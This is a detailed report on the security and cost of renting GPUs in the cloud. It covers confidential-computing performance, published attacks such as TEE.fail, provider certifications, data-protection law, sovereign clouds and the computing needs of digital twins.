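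Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic between up to eight GPUs, but software support came later. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed confidential mode for the B200 only with a single GPU. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid (2026) had tested eight B200s with encrypted links in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

Blackwell can also encrypt the connection to the CPU directly, which would make the bounce buffer unnecessary. This requires a compatible CPU, firmware and drivers, and Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet support it.

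| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted through a bounce buffer | Encrypted through a bounce buffer, with direct encryption planned |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, behind a firewall | Behind a firewall; sources differ on encryption |
| Most GPUs in one protected virtual machine | Eight, with unencrypted links | Eight |

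Chrapek and colleagues write that Blackwell encrypts its memory too, but Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper for NVIDIA does not list memory encryption among the improvements. A customer who needs it should ask for written confirmation.

Microsoft and Google rent out H100s with confidential mode. The cloud company Corvex put protected servers with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs into production on 3 March 2026 and was among the first to do so, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026). A provider can rent out B200s without turning on confidential mode, so customers should check the exact machine type before ordering. NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin generation extends the protection to a whole rack.

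### How much slower is a protected GPU?

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 7B, a fairly small language model, on an H100 rented from Microsoft. Confidential mode reduced the text the model produced per second by 4.4% to 7.5%. The loss was smallest when the GPU handled many requests together or the requests were long.

They also ran Llama2 on protected Intel CPUs with no GPU. On a single CPU, protection reduced throughput by roughly 5–11%. The largest version, with 70 billion weights, did not fit in one CPU's memory. With two CPUs, the loss under TDX rose to 12–24%, partly because the CPUs had to encrypt everything they sent each other.

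The GPU was much faster, but not always cheaper. When the 7B model answered one short request at a time, each word cost up to twice as much on the confidential GPU as on a confidential CPU rented at Google's spot prices. With 128 requests at once, the two cost about the same. A company that uses a small model only occasionally may therefore not need a confidential GPU.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on an H100 rented from Google. At 10 requests a second, Mistral-7B's output fell 15.0%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B was sent 5 requests a second, and its output fell 17.5%, from 994 to 820 tokens a second.

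The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower, protected speed. Those percentages show how much extra GPU time a customer needs to do the same work with protection. If the provider charges $3.92 per GPU-hour and nothing extra for confidential mode, a million tokens would cost $0.88 instead of $0.75 with Mistral and $1.33 instead of $1.10 with Qwen3.

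In the same test, users waited 22% longer for the first word from Mistral with protection on, and 28% longer from Qwen3. These figures are a poor guide to a normal service because the GPU was badly overloaded. The wait was nearly five minutes even without protection, and most of it was spent in a queue because the GPU could finish only about 1.5 Mistral requests a second.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress. Mistral then took 12–16% longer to finish a typical request. Qwen3 reached its maximum speed at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection and about 40 without. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% spare capacity and then measuring the real workload.

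On Blackwell, the results depend heavily on the software.

| Test | Hardware | Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
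| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training two AI models | 10–12% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but throughput fell by more than 2% in 12 of the company's own 14 measurements. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably also benefits from low reported losses, although they did report the 39% loss. Before paying for a protected GPU, a customer should run a short test with the software they plan to use.

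### Why communication causes most of the delay

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own arithmetic. The delay comes from communication across a protected boundary, so it depends on how often the GPU communicates and how much data it moves.

Protection makes large transfers much slower. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 gigabytes a second from the CPU to a B200 without protection and 3.5 with it. At those speeds, loading a 16-gigabyte AI model takes about 4.6 seconds instead of 0.3. In another of their tests, protected transfers reached about 10 gigabytes a second. Adding CPU threads did not speed them up, because only about one CPU core at a time could encrypt data for each GPU.

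A language model usually stays in GPU memory once it has loaded, and the text going in and out is tiny. For this kind of work, the number of commands matters more than the amount of data. Starting one small routine on a B200 took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, an increase of about 12 microseconds. One model needed about 185 separate commands for each step of its answers:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

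The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds on a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of routines and sending it to the GPU as one command. In a simplified test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

The standard software also made the GPU keep stopping in confidential mode. Normally, the GPU starts calculating the next word while the last one is still on its way back to the CPU, but in confidential mode the software waited for each copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which removed nearly all of the delay. Differences like these may explain why the two H100 studies disagree, though Wang and colleagues did not measure the causes.

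Better software helps less when several GPUs exchange a lot of data. Encryption reduced the speed of typical group exchanges between B200s by about 10%, and small messages took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Training involves constant exchanges, so it lost 10–12% of its speed even on a well-configured system.

These studies tested only AI models, but the same reasoning should apply to physical simulations. A simulation that fits in one GPU's memory should lose little speed if its software groups commands together, but one that passes data to the CPU at every step could lose far more.

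### What customers have to take on trust

NVIDIA has published little about how confidential mode works inside the GPU, and much of the software is closed. Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct the design from patents, open parts of the driver and their own experiments on an H100.

Researchers tested the firewall by trying to read about 4.2 million control addresses on the GPU from outside the protected virtual machine. In normal mode, about 8% returned a value. In confidential mode, all but 1,042 returned zero or an error. The firewall blocks most access, but NVIDIA has not documented what all the addresses that remain readable do or why they need to stay open.

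Gu and colleagues also found that when the driver sends a command to the GPU's control processor, it encrypts the contents but leaves the surrounding labels readable. The provider could use these labels to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing them. Large transfers took measurably longer than small ones, so their timing could reveal how much data was moving. The signals that confirm the GPU has wiped its memory were also unprotected.

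None of these findings let the researchers read a customer's data. The findings are still a reason for caution, because the researchers could not inspect the closed software that handles most of the customer's calculations. The researchers reported the problems to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the labels and making transfer times less revealing.

Even a perfect design would require trust in the manufacturers. NVIDIA makes the GPU, signs its firmware, publishes the correct measurements and runs a service that checks the GPU's attestation reports. If NVIDIA signed faulty or malicious firmware, the GPU would still pass attestation. The customer also has to trust Intel or AMD, whose CPU protects the virtual machine. Confidential computing replaces trust in many people at the provider with trust in two chip companies. This is probably better for most customers, since those companies have no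 physical access to the server.

Confidential computing also does not guarantee that the service keeps running. The provider can always switch off the machine.

### Reading secrets from the memory slot

The most serious attack on this system is TEE.fail, announced in October 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that fits between a server's memory module and its slot and records all traffic between them. The researchers built it with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

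The recorded data was encrypted, but the CPU's memory encryption lacks the changing counter that protects messages to the GPU, so writing the same value to the same place twice produces the same encrypted value. The researchers could therefore build a dictionary that matched encrypted values to the originals. They watched Intel's security software sign a report, used the dictionary to look up the encrypted values involved, and worked out the software's secret key.

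With that key, they could sign false attestation reports for any computer. The attack on a GPU customer then works like this:

1. The attacker runs an ordinary, unprotected virtual machine and signs a report saying that Intel's TDX protects it.
2. The attacker obtains a genuine report from a confidential NVIDIA GPU in a different computer.
3. The customer checks both reports, finds them valid and sends the keys to the data.
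4. The attacker decrypts and reads everything.

The researchers demonstrated this with Phala Network's dstack, a tool for running programs in protected virtual machines. They did not break the GPU's own encryption, but it did not protect the data because the customer had sent the keys to the wrong machine. The H100's unencrypted memory may be harder to attack than the CPU's encrypted memory, because it is sealed inside the GPU package while the CPU's memory plugs into a slot.

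The attacker needs access to the server and control of its operating system. A cloud provider has both, unlike a stranger on the internet, who has neither. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of the attack as taking three minutes, though preparing the equipment takes longer.

Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it already considered physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD, whose protected virtual machines the researchers also attacked, gave the same reason for not planning a fix in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

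It is reasonable for Intel and AMD to leave the building's security to the data centre, but customers should understand that they "must ensure they trust their cloud", as Chuang and colleagues conclude, which many hoped to avoid. NVIDIA's position is also awkward. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against devices attached to DDR memory among the goals of its confidential mode, but the GPU relies on the CPU for that protection.

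Intel has told the researchers that a software update cannot change the memory encryption in its current CPUs. Customers can instead accept reports only from CPUs they know are in a secure building, or use a service that verifies a server's location. Both methods make it harder for a criminal with a server at home to pose as a reputable cloud, but neither helps if the attackers run the secure building.

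Some later attacks needed no device. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a flaw that let a malicious cloud host read the memory of AMD-protected virtual machines and forge attestation reports. The attacker changes the server's start-up firmware, which the provider controls, so that it leaves some memory settings unlocked. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* appears to describe the same flaw. AMD rated it 5.9 out of 10 for severity and has released or scheduled fixes.

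AMD has sometimes fixed flaws that require physical access to exploit, too. In December 2025 it released updates for one that could let an attacker run their own code on its security processor, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as out of scope. Customers should therefore release their keys only to servers with up-to-date firmware.

For most businesses, confidential computing is worth using when the slowdown is small. It protects against curious administrators, stolen passwords and many flaws in the provider's software. These threats are more likely than a provider attaching devices to its own memory. It also limits what a provider can hand over in response to a legal demand. A company whose designs would be worth millions to the provider or its government should not rely on confidential computing alone.

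### Keeping sensitive work in-house

The simplest alternative is to run the sensitive steps on the company's own machines and rent GPUs for everything else. For example, a manufacturer could remove customer names and locations from its sensor readings before uploading them. This costs little if an ordinary computer can do the work. The approach is less useful when the secret is the pump's shape, because the simulation needs it.

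The company would then need its own GPU. The illustrative $40,000 GPU costs $6.25 per useful hour if an engineering firm uses it 40 hours a week. Renting an H100 costs $3.92 an hour, or the equivalent of $4.61 to $4.75 after allowing for the slowdown that Wang and colleagues measured. Protection therefore makes owning only slightly more attractive, lowering the break-even point from 38% of the year to about 32%. The owner also has to defend the machine against hackers.

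### Training together without sharing data

Federated learning lets several organisations train one AI model without pooling their data. Suppose five factories want a model that predicts pump breakdowns. Each trains a copy on its own sensor readings and sends only the changes in the model's weights to a central server. The server averages the changes and returns the improved model, and the factories repeat the process many times.

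Every factory needs enough computing power to train the model, and the exchanges take time. A model with 3 billion weights produces about 6 gigabytes of changes in each round, which take eight minutes to upload on a 100-megabit connection. The uploads alone would take more than five days over a thousand rounds. Engineers can reduce the upload time by compressing the changes or sending them less often.

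The changes can also reveal something about the readings behind them. One solution is to run the central server in a trusted execution environment, which combines federated learning with confidential computing. But federated learning only works for training AI models, so it does not help a company that wants to run a private simulation on someone else's GPU.

### Calculating with encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a provider calculate with data it cannot read. In a simplified example, a customer hides the numbers 3 and 4 by sending 2³ and 2⁴, which are 8 and 16. The provider multiplies them to get 128, and the customer, who knows the rule, converts 128, or 2⁷, back to 7. The provider has added 3 and 4 without receiving either number. Anyone could guess this rule, so real systems use much harder mathematics, but they also need longer calculations on the encrypted numbers to carry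 out simple operations on the originals.

Homomorphic encryption keeps data secret without requiring the customer to trust the provider or the chip maker, but it is extremely slow. Chrapek and colleagues report that it can take up to 10,000 times the normal computing time and data size, and that even simple image recognition takes minutes. At that rate, a calculation that normally takes an H100 one hour and costs $3.92 would take more than a year and cost about $39,000. Homomorphic encryption is therefore practical only for small calculations, such as adding up confidential meter readings. It also does not, by itself, prove that the provider did the right calculation, so a customer who depends on the answer needs a separate way to check it.

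## Who is responsible for security, and what do certificates and laws guarantee?

A GPU cloud provider secures its buildings, its hardware and the software it runs itself, while customers secure their own accounts, settings and data. A certificate shows that an auditor has checked the provider's procedures, but it seldom shows that one customer cannot reach another's data on a particular GPU. European law gives customers some rights against providers, but storing data in Europe does not always keep it out of reach of American courts.

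### Who secures what

Cloud companies share responsibility for security with their customers, an arrangement they call the shared responsibility model. In AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon handles security "of" the cloud and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. The split depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine has to update its operating system and set up its firewall. If a customer only stores files, Amazon takes care of the operating system, but the customer still has to decide who can open each file.

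For GPUs, the usual division is as follows.

| Task | Bare metal | Virtual machine | Managed AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, hardware and firmware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hypervisor | None | Provider | Provider, if there is one |
| Operating system and GPU driver | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| AI model and other programs | Customer | Customer | Mostly provider |
| Accounts, permissions and data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

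The last row never changes. Microsoft makes customers responsible for their data, accounts, access rights and own devices in every type of service.

Some of the customer's duties are easy to miss. Verda's *Shared Responsibility Model* leaves backups to anyone who rents a GPU machine, so a customer without backups could lose everything on it. CoreWeave's *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* makes clients responsible for all the software they run in their containers, including anything malicious they download by mistake. Nebius' *Security you can rely on* lists encryption as a shared duty, because customers choose between encrypted storage and faster unencrypted storage. An engineer who picks the faster option to speed up a simulation may not realise this is also a security decision.

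### The Snowflake thefts

In 2024 criminals stole data from at least 165 customers of Snowflake, a company that stores data in the cloud. They logged in with passwords that malware had been collecting from other companies' computers since as early as 2020, so they did not need to break into Snowflake itself.

The login details for at least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used had already been exposed, according to TechTarget, and in many cases the customer had never changed the password. The accounts also lacked multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The security company Mandiant traced every theft it investigated to a customer's stolen login details and found no sign of a breach at Snowflake, SecurityWeek reports.

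The stolen data included the call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers. A Canadian man pleaded guilty in August 2026, according to *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (Krebs, 2026).

Under the shared responsibility model, the fault lay with the customers, who had not changed old passwords or turned on multi-factor authentication. But Snowflake could have required multi-factor authentication, and now does, according to Krebs (2026) in *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions*. A good provider should require it even if the contract leaves the choice to the customer. A thief with an engineer's password could copy drawings and models from a GPU account in the same way.

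Regulators may also hold the customer responsible. In 2019 the bank Capital One announced that a former Amazon employee had used a badly configured firewall to access data on about 106 million people. Amazon distanced itself from the flaw, according to CIO Dive. The OCC (2020), which supervises US national banks, fined the bank $80 million because it had not set up an effective way to assess risks before moving major systems to the cloud.

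### What auditors check

Few customers can inspect a data centre themselves, so providers pay outside auditors to do it.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The design of security controls on one date | An accounting firm |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether the controls worked over several months | An accounting firm |
| ISO 27001 | The company's system for managing security risks | A certification body |
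| FedRAMP | Cloud services for US federal agencies, against government requirements | Usually an independent assessor, with government review |
| C5 (Germany) | Cloud security controls, with details of data locations and legal jurisdiction | An independent auditor |
| SecNumCloud (France) | Technical security and protection from non-European law | Approved evaluators and the state cybersecurity agency, ANSSI |

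A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is compulsory. The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is a typical example of how narrow the scope can be. The auditor judged the design of one software platform's security controls as of 1 August 2025. The report is not evidence that staff later followed those controls, or that METR's other systems are secure.

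A company certified under ISO 27001, an international security standard, decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. For example, a cloud provider's certificate may cover its head office and main cloud but leave out a newly opened data centre. The company also decides which of the standard's 93 listed controls apply, and has to justify any it leaves out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

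The EU has also been working on a single certificate for cloud services, known as EUCS. Governments disagreed for years about whether its highest level should require protection from foreign law, and the EU had not adopted the scheme by the start of 2026.

Auditors mostly check whether a company follows its own rules. If those rules allow 90 days to install an urgent update, a provider that takes 80 days can pass the audit. Auditors do not normally rent two GPUs and try to read one's memory from the other. FedRAMP comes closest to such a test, because its guidance on penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a system, includes attacks by one tenant on another. Even a good result on that test would not prove that the provider correctly set up a server rented a year later.

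Customers should also check dates and read the documents behind the logos. Fluidstack's *Security built for high-stakes AI* offers a penetration test from October 2024, which was more than two years old by December 2026. It also displays "GDPR" beside its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 badges, although the GDPR is a law the company must obey anyway. Hyperstack has listed ISO 27001 among its "upcoming" certifications, which is not enough for a customer who needs the certificate.

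### How the providers compare

ClusterMAX, a rating system run by SemiAnalysis, is the most detailed public comparison of GPU clouds. SemiAnalysis staff test providers' machines, read their documents and interview their customers. *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* lists security as one of ten criteria and explains that the ratings compare each provider with its competitors. A high rating therefore does not guarantee strong security.

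In *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), SemiAnalysis reviewed 77 of the 323 providers it knew of and rated only 19 Bronze or better. CoreWeave and Nebius are Platinum, and Google Cloud and Oracle are Gold. Microsoft Azure and smaller companies such as Lambda are Silver.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest here too, as it sells research and helps arrange GPU rentals. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) states that none of the company's income from clients depends on particular ratings. SemiAnalysis also reports refusing a provider's two requests in 2026 to remove or soften an unfavourable finding. These are its own assurances, but its technical findings are specific enough for providers to dispute.

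*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 GPU clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026. The testers looked only for flaws and mistakes that others had already described publicly, some more than three years earlier.

At one neocloud, several customers shared the software that managed their containers, and much of it was more than two years out of date. The testers could run their own code in a second customer account they also owned. Another customer sold access to AI models, so its users' prompts were at risk even though those users had never chosen this GPU cloud.

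Another provider gave customers a monitoring page that was meant to show only their own machines. But the access key behind the page could fetch activity records for every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. The testers found project names, GPU use and similar details, which can reveal what a customer is working on without exposing the customer's data.

A third mistake involved InfiniBand, a fast network that connects GPU servers. Providers separate tenants on it with numbered keys. One provider had left the default key active alongside the new one, and the testers could see 532 names of machines and connections, some belonging to other customers.

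The testers also found that a tenant on at least one server could reach the network card's processor, which enforces the separation between tenants. Reinstalling the server's software would not undo any changes the tenant made there.

At several providers, testers could still exploit the container flaw that NVIDIA had fixed in July 2025. They escaped from their containers but remained inside a virtual machine, which they did not try to break out of.

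The providers had fixed the problems, or confirmed in writing that they had, before the article appeared. The findings are individual cases, so they are more useful as a list of things to check than as an estimate of how many neoclouds are unsafe. The test machines may also have been unusual, since one provider said it had left out a network key in its hurry to hand them over.

Hyperscalers generally have more experience of separating tenants and better ways of learning about flaws. Microsoft and Google pay outside researchers six-figure sums for reporting the most serious ones, while Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud, Together, that had a paid programme for reporting flaws. Azure also passed four software checks that an unnamed Bronze provider failed. But Azure's NVIDIA driver was out of date in one set-up, so customers should check a hyperscaler's software versions too.

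A good neocloud can match the hyperscalers on security. According to Patel and colleagues, CoreWeave used to put several customers in one Kubernetes cluster but now gives each its own because the old design was not secure. CoreWeave rents out bare-metal servers, while Nebius, according to SemiAnalysis, runs customers' work inside virtual machines even when they rent all eight GPUs in a server. Both companies have the top rating, so either design can be acceptable if the provider runs it well.

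Marketplaces are the riskiest choice for sensitive data. They connect customers with machines owned by other companies or private individuals, who may be able to open the case or control the operating system. The marketplace's certificate may not cover these owners. In 2025 SemiAnalysis criticised some platforms for using hosts without SOC 2 reports, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*.

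That November, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* rated Vast.ai and Runpod as Bronze, and Salad, Akash and Clore as Underperforming. Such services are reasonable for public data or a test scene, but a pump manufacturer should not send its unreleased designs to a stranger's computer.

### Where data can be and who can demand it

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about identifiable people. This includes records of which employee operated a pump, but not the pump's shape. The customer is normally the controller, who decides why and how to use the data, and the cloud provider is a processor, who acts on the customer's instructions. They need a written contract, and both must protect the data. The most serious violations can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

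The GDPR allows personal data to leave Europe only if there is a legal basis for the transfer. For transfers to many US companies, that basis is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. The EU's highest court struck down both of the framework's predecessors, so a customer that relies on it should have a fallback.

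Many providers let customers choose where to store their data, but the location does not determine which governments can demand it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control if they receive a valid warrant or other legal order, even if the data is in another country. A US court can therefore order Amazon to hand over data stored in Frankfurt. The same may be true of a European provider with enough business in the United States, such as Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam and also runs American data centres.

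A provider can then face conflicting duties, because under the GDPR a foreign court order does not by itself justify handing over personal data. The provider can ask the US court to take the conflict into account. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that reduce such conflicts, but it had none with the EU at the start of 2026.

In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval, but said this had not happened. Amazon says that since it began counting in 2020, it has given the US government no content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. The risk of such disclosure is therefore low for most companies, though intelligence agencies have separate powers and their requests are often secret.

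Customers can reduce the risk by keeping their own encryption keys for stored files and by using confidential computing while a GPU processes the data.

Two other EU laws cover data that is not personal. NIS2, a directive on the security of important services, applies to cloud providers as well as energy, water and much of manufacturing. EU countries had to turn it into national law by October 2024, but many were late. A provider has to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. A European pump manufacturer with at least 50 employees would generally also have duties under NIS2, including checking the security of its suppliers, and would keep those duties when renting GPUs from a cloud company.

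Since September 2025, the Data Act has required cloud providers to take reasonable steps to stop foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data, such as design drawings, if that would break European law. Providers must also publish which country's jurisdiction their infrastructure falls under.

The same law makes it easier to leave a careless provider. A provider can require no more than two months' notice, and then normally has 30 days to help the customer move. Switching charges will be banned from January 2027, but a customer who leaves a long GPU contract early may still owe a penalty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed looser rules for custom-made services and smaller providers, so customers should check which rules cover their contract.

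### Are sovereign clouds worth the cost?

A sovereign cloud is meant to keep data, staff and legal control within one country or region. In practice, the term covers several arrangements. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026 under a German subsidiary, but the parent company is still American. S3NS, a company controlled by the defence firm Thales, runs Google's cloud technology in French data centres and has SecNumCloud approval. OVHcloud is a French company with its own cloud.

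The main argument for a sovereign cloud is that foreign courts and governments have less power over it. This matters to a defence supplier or a water company because a data leak or a sudden loss of service could endanger people. The US limit on GPU rentals to Chinese companies, introduced in November 2026, is an example of a government changing access at short notice. European customers could reasonably worry about depending on decisions made in Washington, even though this limit is not aimed at them.

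Cost is the most common objection to sovereign clouds. A smaller provider buys fewer GPUs and has fewer customers to share the expense of separate staff and software. If a sovereign cloud charged 20% more than the median H100 price of $3.92 an hour, eight GPUs would cost about $55,000 more a year. A small engineering firm might be less willing to pay that than a defence company.

Scale is a bigger problem for anyone training large AI models. Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in its German sovereign cloud by 2040. By Epoch AI's estimates, that would pay for less than a quarter of a one-gigawatt data centre, even if all of it went on AI computing. A manufacturer that needs eight GPUs is much less likely to reach a capacity limit.

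European ownership also does not guarantee a better service. SemiAnalysis rated OVHcloud and the German company Hetzner as Underperforming in November 2025, though that rating can reflect old GPUs or missing features as well as poor security. Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam, received a Platinum rating, but its American business weakens any claim that it is beyond the reach of US law.

All these clouds depend heavily on American chips. If the US government restricted exports to Europe, a sovereign cloud could keep running its existing GPUs, but might be unable to get security updates for them or buy more. A sovereign cloud therefore protects data from foreign legal demands better than it protects the supply of computing power.

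The extra cost of a sovereign cloud is easiest to justify when a foreign legal demand or a loss of service would do serious harm. Most manufacturers are more likely to be harmed by a stolen password, which a sovereign cloud does not prevent. For them, turning on multi-factor authentication is a better first step than paying more for a different jurisdiction.

### What to ask a provider

A customer with sensitive data should ask for evidence before signing and put the important answers in the contract. Patel and colleagues recommend contract terms that require separate networks for each tenant and list the InfiniBand keys the provider must set. Customers can also check some answers themselves with a free SemiAnalysis tool, which compares the software on a rented machine with the oldest versions SemiAnalysis considers safe.

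| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who shares my server, GPU and network, and what separates us? | A written description of the set-up, with the same terms in the contract |
| How quickly do you install security updates? | Current versions of the driver, firmware and container software, with installation dates |
| What do you clean between customers? | A procedure covering drives, GPU memory and network cards, with a sample record |
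| Has anyone tried to break from one tenant into another? | A recent report from independent testers that names the GPU service |
| What do your certificates cover? | The full SOC 2 Type 2 report and the ISO 27001 scope, naming the service and data centre |
| Can your staff read my data? | A log of staff access or, with confidential computing, an attestation report that the customer can verify |
| Who owns the machines? | A list of the owners and subcontractors, with their own certificates |
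| Where is my data, including backups? | A list of locations in the contract |
| Which governments can demand my data? | The company's ownership, its published jurisdiction and its record of government requests |
| When will you tell me about a breach? | A deadline in the contract, with the compensation the provider would owe |
| How can I leave? | Notice periods, any penalty, and a promise to return and then delete the data |

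## What does a digital twin need from the cloud, in computing and in security?

A digital twin needs a GPU for only part of its work, and the kind of GPU depends on the task. A small twin that displays sensor readings might cost about $12 a month in cloud services, while a detailed model of the world's climate runs on hundreds of servers. The most important security choice is whether the twin can only receive data from equipment or can also control it.

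### Which parts of a twin need a GPU?

*Enabling Spatial Digital Twins* (Ali, Cheema and colleagues, 2023) divides the technology behind a twin of a building or city into four layers, from collecting data to simulating and displaying the place. The breakdown of the work below is more useful for choosing hardware. The times are typical values and vary widely.

| Work | Suitable hardware | How often | How quickly |
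|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting sensor data | Ordinary CPU | All the time | Seconds or minutes for a temperature, milliseconds for a fast machine |
| Simulating physics | Many CPUs, or GPUs that are fast at high-precision arithmetic | When a design or forecast changes | Minutes to weeks |
| Running a learned approximation | AI GPU to train it, often a small GPU or CPU to run it | Training occasionally, running with each new set of readings | Milliseconds to seconds |
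| Drawing the scene | Graphics GPU | While somebody is looking | About 30 images a second |

Processing sensor data rarely requires a GPU. A waterworks with 100 sensors, each sending 100 bytes a second, produces about 0.9 gigabytes a day, which an ordinary server can easily handle. A single vibration sensor that takes 20,000 two-byte readings a second produces about 3.5 gigabytes a day, but a small computer on site can reduce those readings to a few summary figures before sending them. *Advancing Security with Digital Twins* (Airehenbuwa, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a bridge-monitoring twin in Vietnam that processes data locally in this way before the cloud analyses it.

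Physical simulation needs far more computing, but often only occasionally. Boston's digital twin, for example, can calculate how much shadow a proposed tower would cast on a park. The city presumably needs to run this calculation only when somebody proposes or changes a building, so renting computing power suits this work well.

Some simulations also need double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits. Without it, rounding errors can grow until the answer is useless. The advertised speeds of AI chips are usually for numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a customer running these simulations should compare double-precision speeds instead.

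### Doing the slow work in advance

A digital twin can sometimes react quickly because it did the slow calculations beforehand. Henneking and colleagues took this approach with their Cascadia tsunami twin, which uses pressure sensor data to work out how the seabed has moved and then predicts the waves. A useful warning has to arrive within about a minute, but they estimate that a conventional method would take 50 years on 512 GPUs.

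The shortcut depends on two properties of the equations. If the same seabed movement happens ten seconds later, it produces the same waves ten seconds later, and if two movements happen together, their effects add up. The researchers therefore needed only 621 simulations, one for each of 600 sensors and 21 forecast locations, and could combine the results to represent any earthquake.

Each simulation took 52 minutes on 512 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and all the simulations together took 538 hours. That is about 275,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $440,000 at $1.60 per GPU-hour, the median rent for GPUs of that generation. Afterwards, the twin could reconstruct the seabed's movement in less than 0.2 seconds on the same 512 GPUs, and predict wave heights at the 21 locations in less than a millisecond on one GPU.

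This difference greatly affects the cost of staying ready, because the date of an earthquake isn't known in advance and the GPUs have to be available all year. At $1.60 an hour, 512 GPUs would cost about $7.2 million a year and one would cost about $14,000. A warning centre that needs only the wave heights should therefore pay for one GPU, or even an ordinary computer, since Henneking and colleagues say the final calculation does not need a supercomputer.

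The computing times were measured, but the earthquake was simulated and the 600 sensors do not exist. The test therefore shows that the twin can calculate fast enough, but not how accurate its warnings would be in a real earthquake. The calculations needed double precision because single precision was unstable.

The shortcut does not work for every twin. The water inside a pump is turbulent, so the effects of two changes do not simply add up. An engineer can instead train an AI model on the results of many simulations and use it as a fast approximation.

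*ACE2-NEMO* (2026) combines a learned model of the atmosphere with a conventional physical model of the ocean. The learned model takes less than a second to simulate a day, while the ocean model takes about 20 seconds. The paper estimates that together they use 5.8 kilojoules per simulated day, compared with 16.2 for a conventional climate model called EC-Earth3. The ocean accounts for 5.4 kilojoules in both cases. The learned model therefore reduces the energy for everything else by a factor of 27, from 10.8 kilojoules to 0.4, but the total falls only to about a third. A faster AI chip would save almost nothing more, because the ocean model now takes most of the time.

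Learned approximations are least reliable in conditions that were missing from their training data. A model trained on healthy pumps might give a wrong answer with high confidence for a pump with a cracked blade, so the owner still needs to run occasional physical simulations to check the model.

### Why can a top AI chip be a poor choice for graphics?

Realistic 3D images are often made with ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through a scene. For each ray, the GPU has to find which of perhaps millions of small triangles the light hits first. Graphics GPUs such as NVIDIA's RTX models have special circuits, called ray-tracing cores, for this search. The A100 and H100 lack these cores because their designers used the space for AI and scientific calculations.

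The choice of GPU can prevent a digital twin from running at all. Isaac Sim is a robot simulator built on Omniverse, NVIDIA's software for building and displaying digital twins. NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Requirements* rules out the A100 and H100 and recommends graphics cards such as the GeForce RTX 5080 instead.

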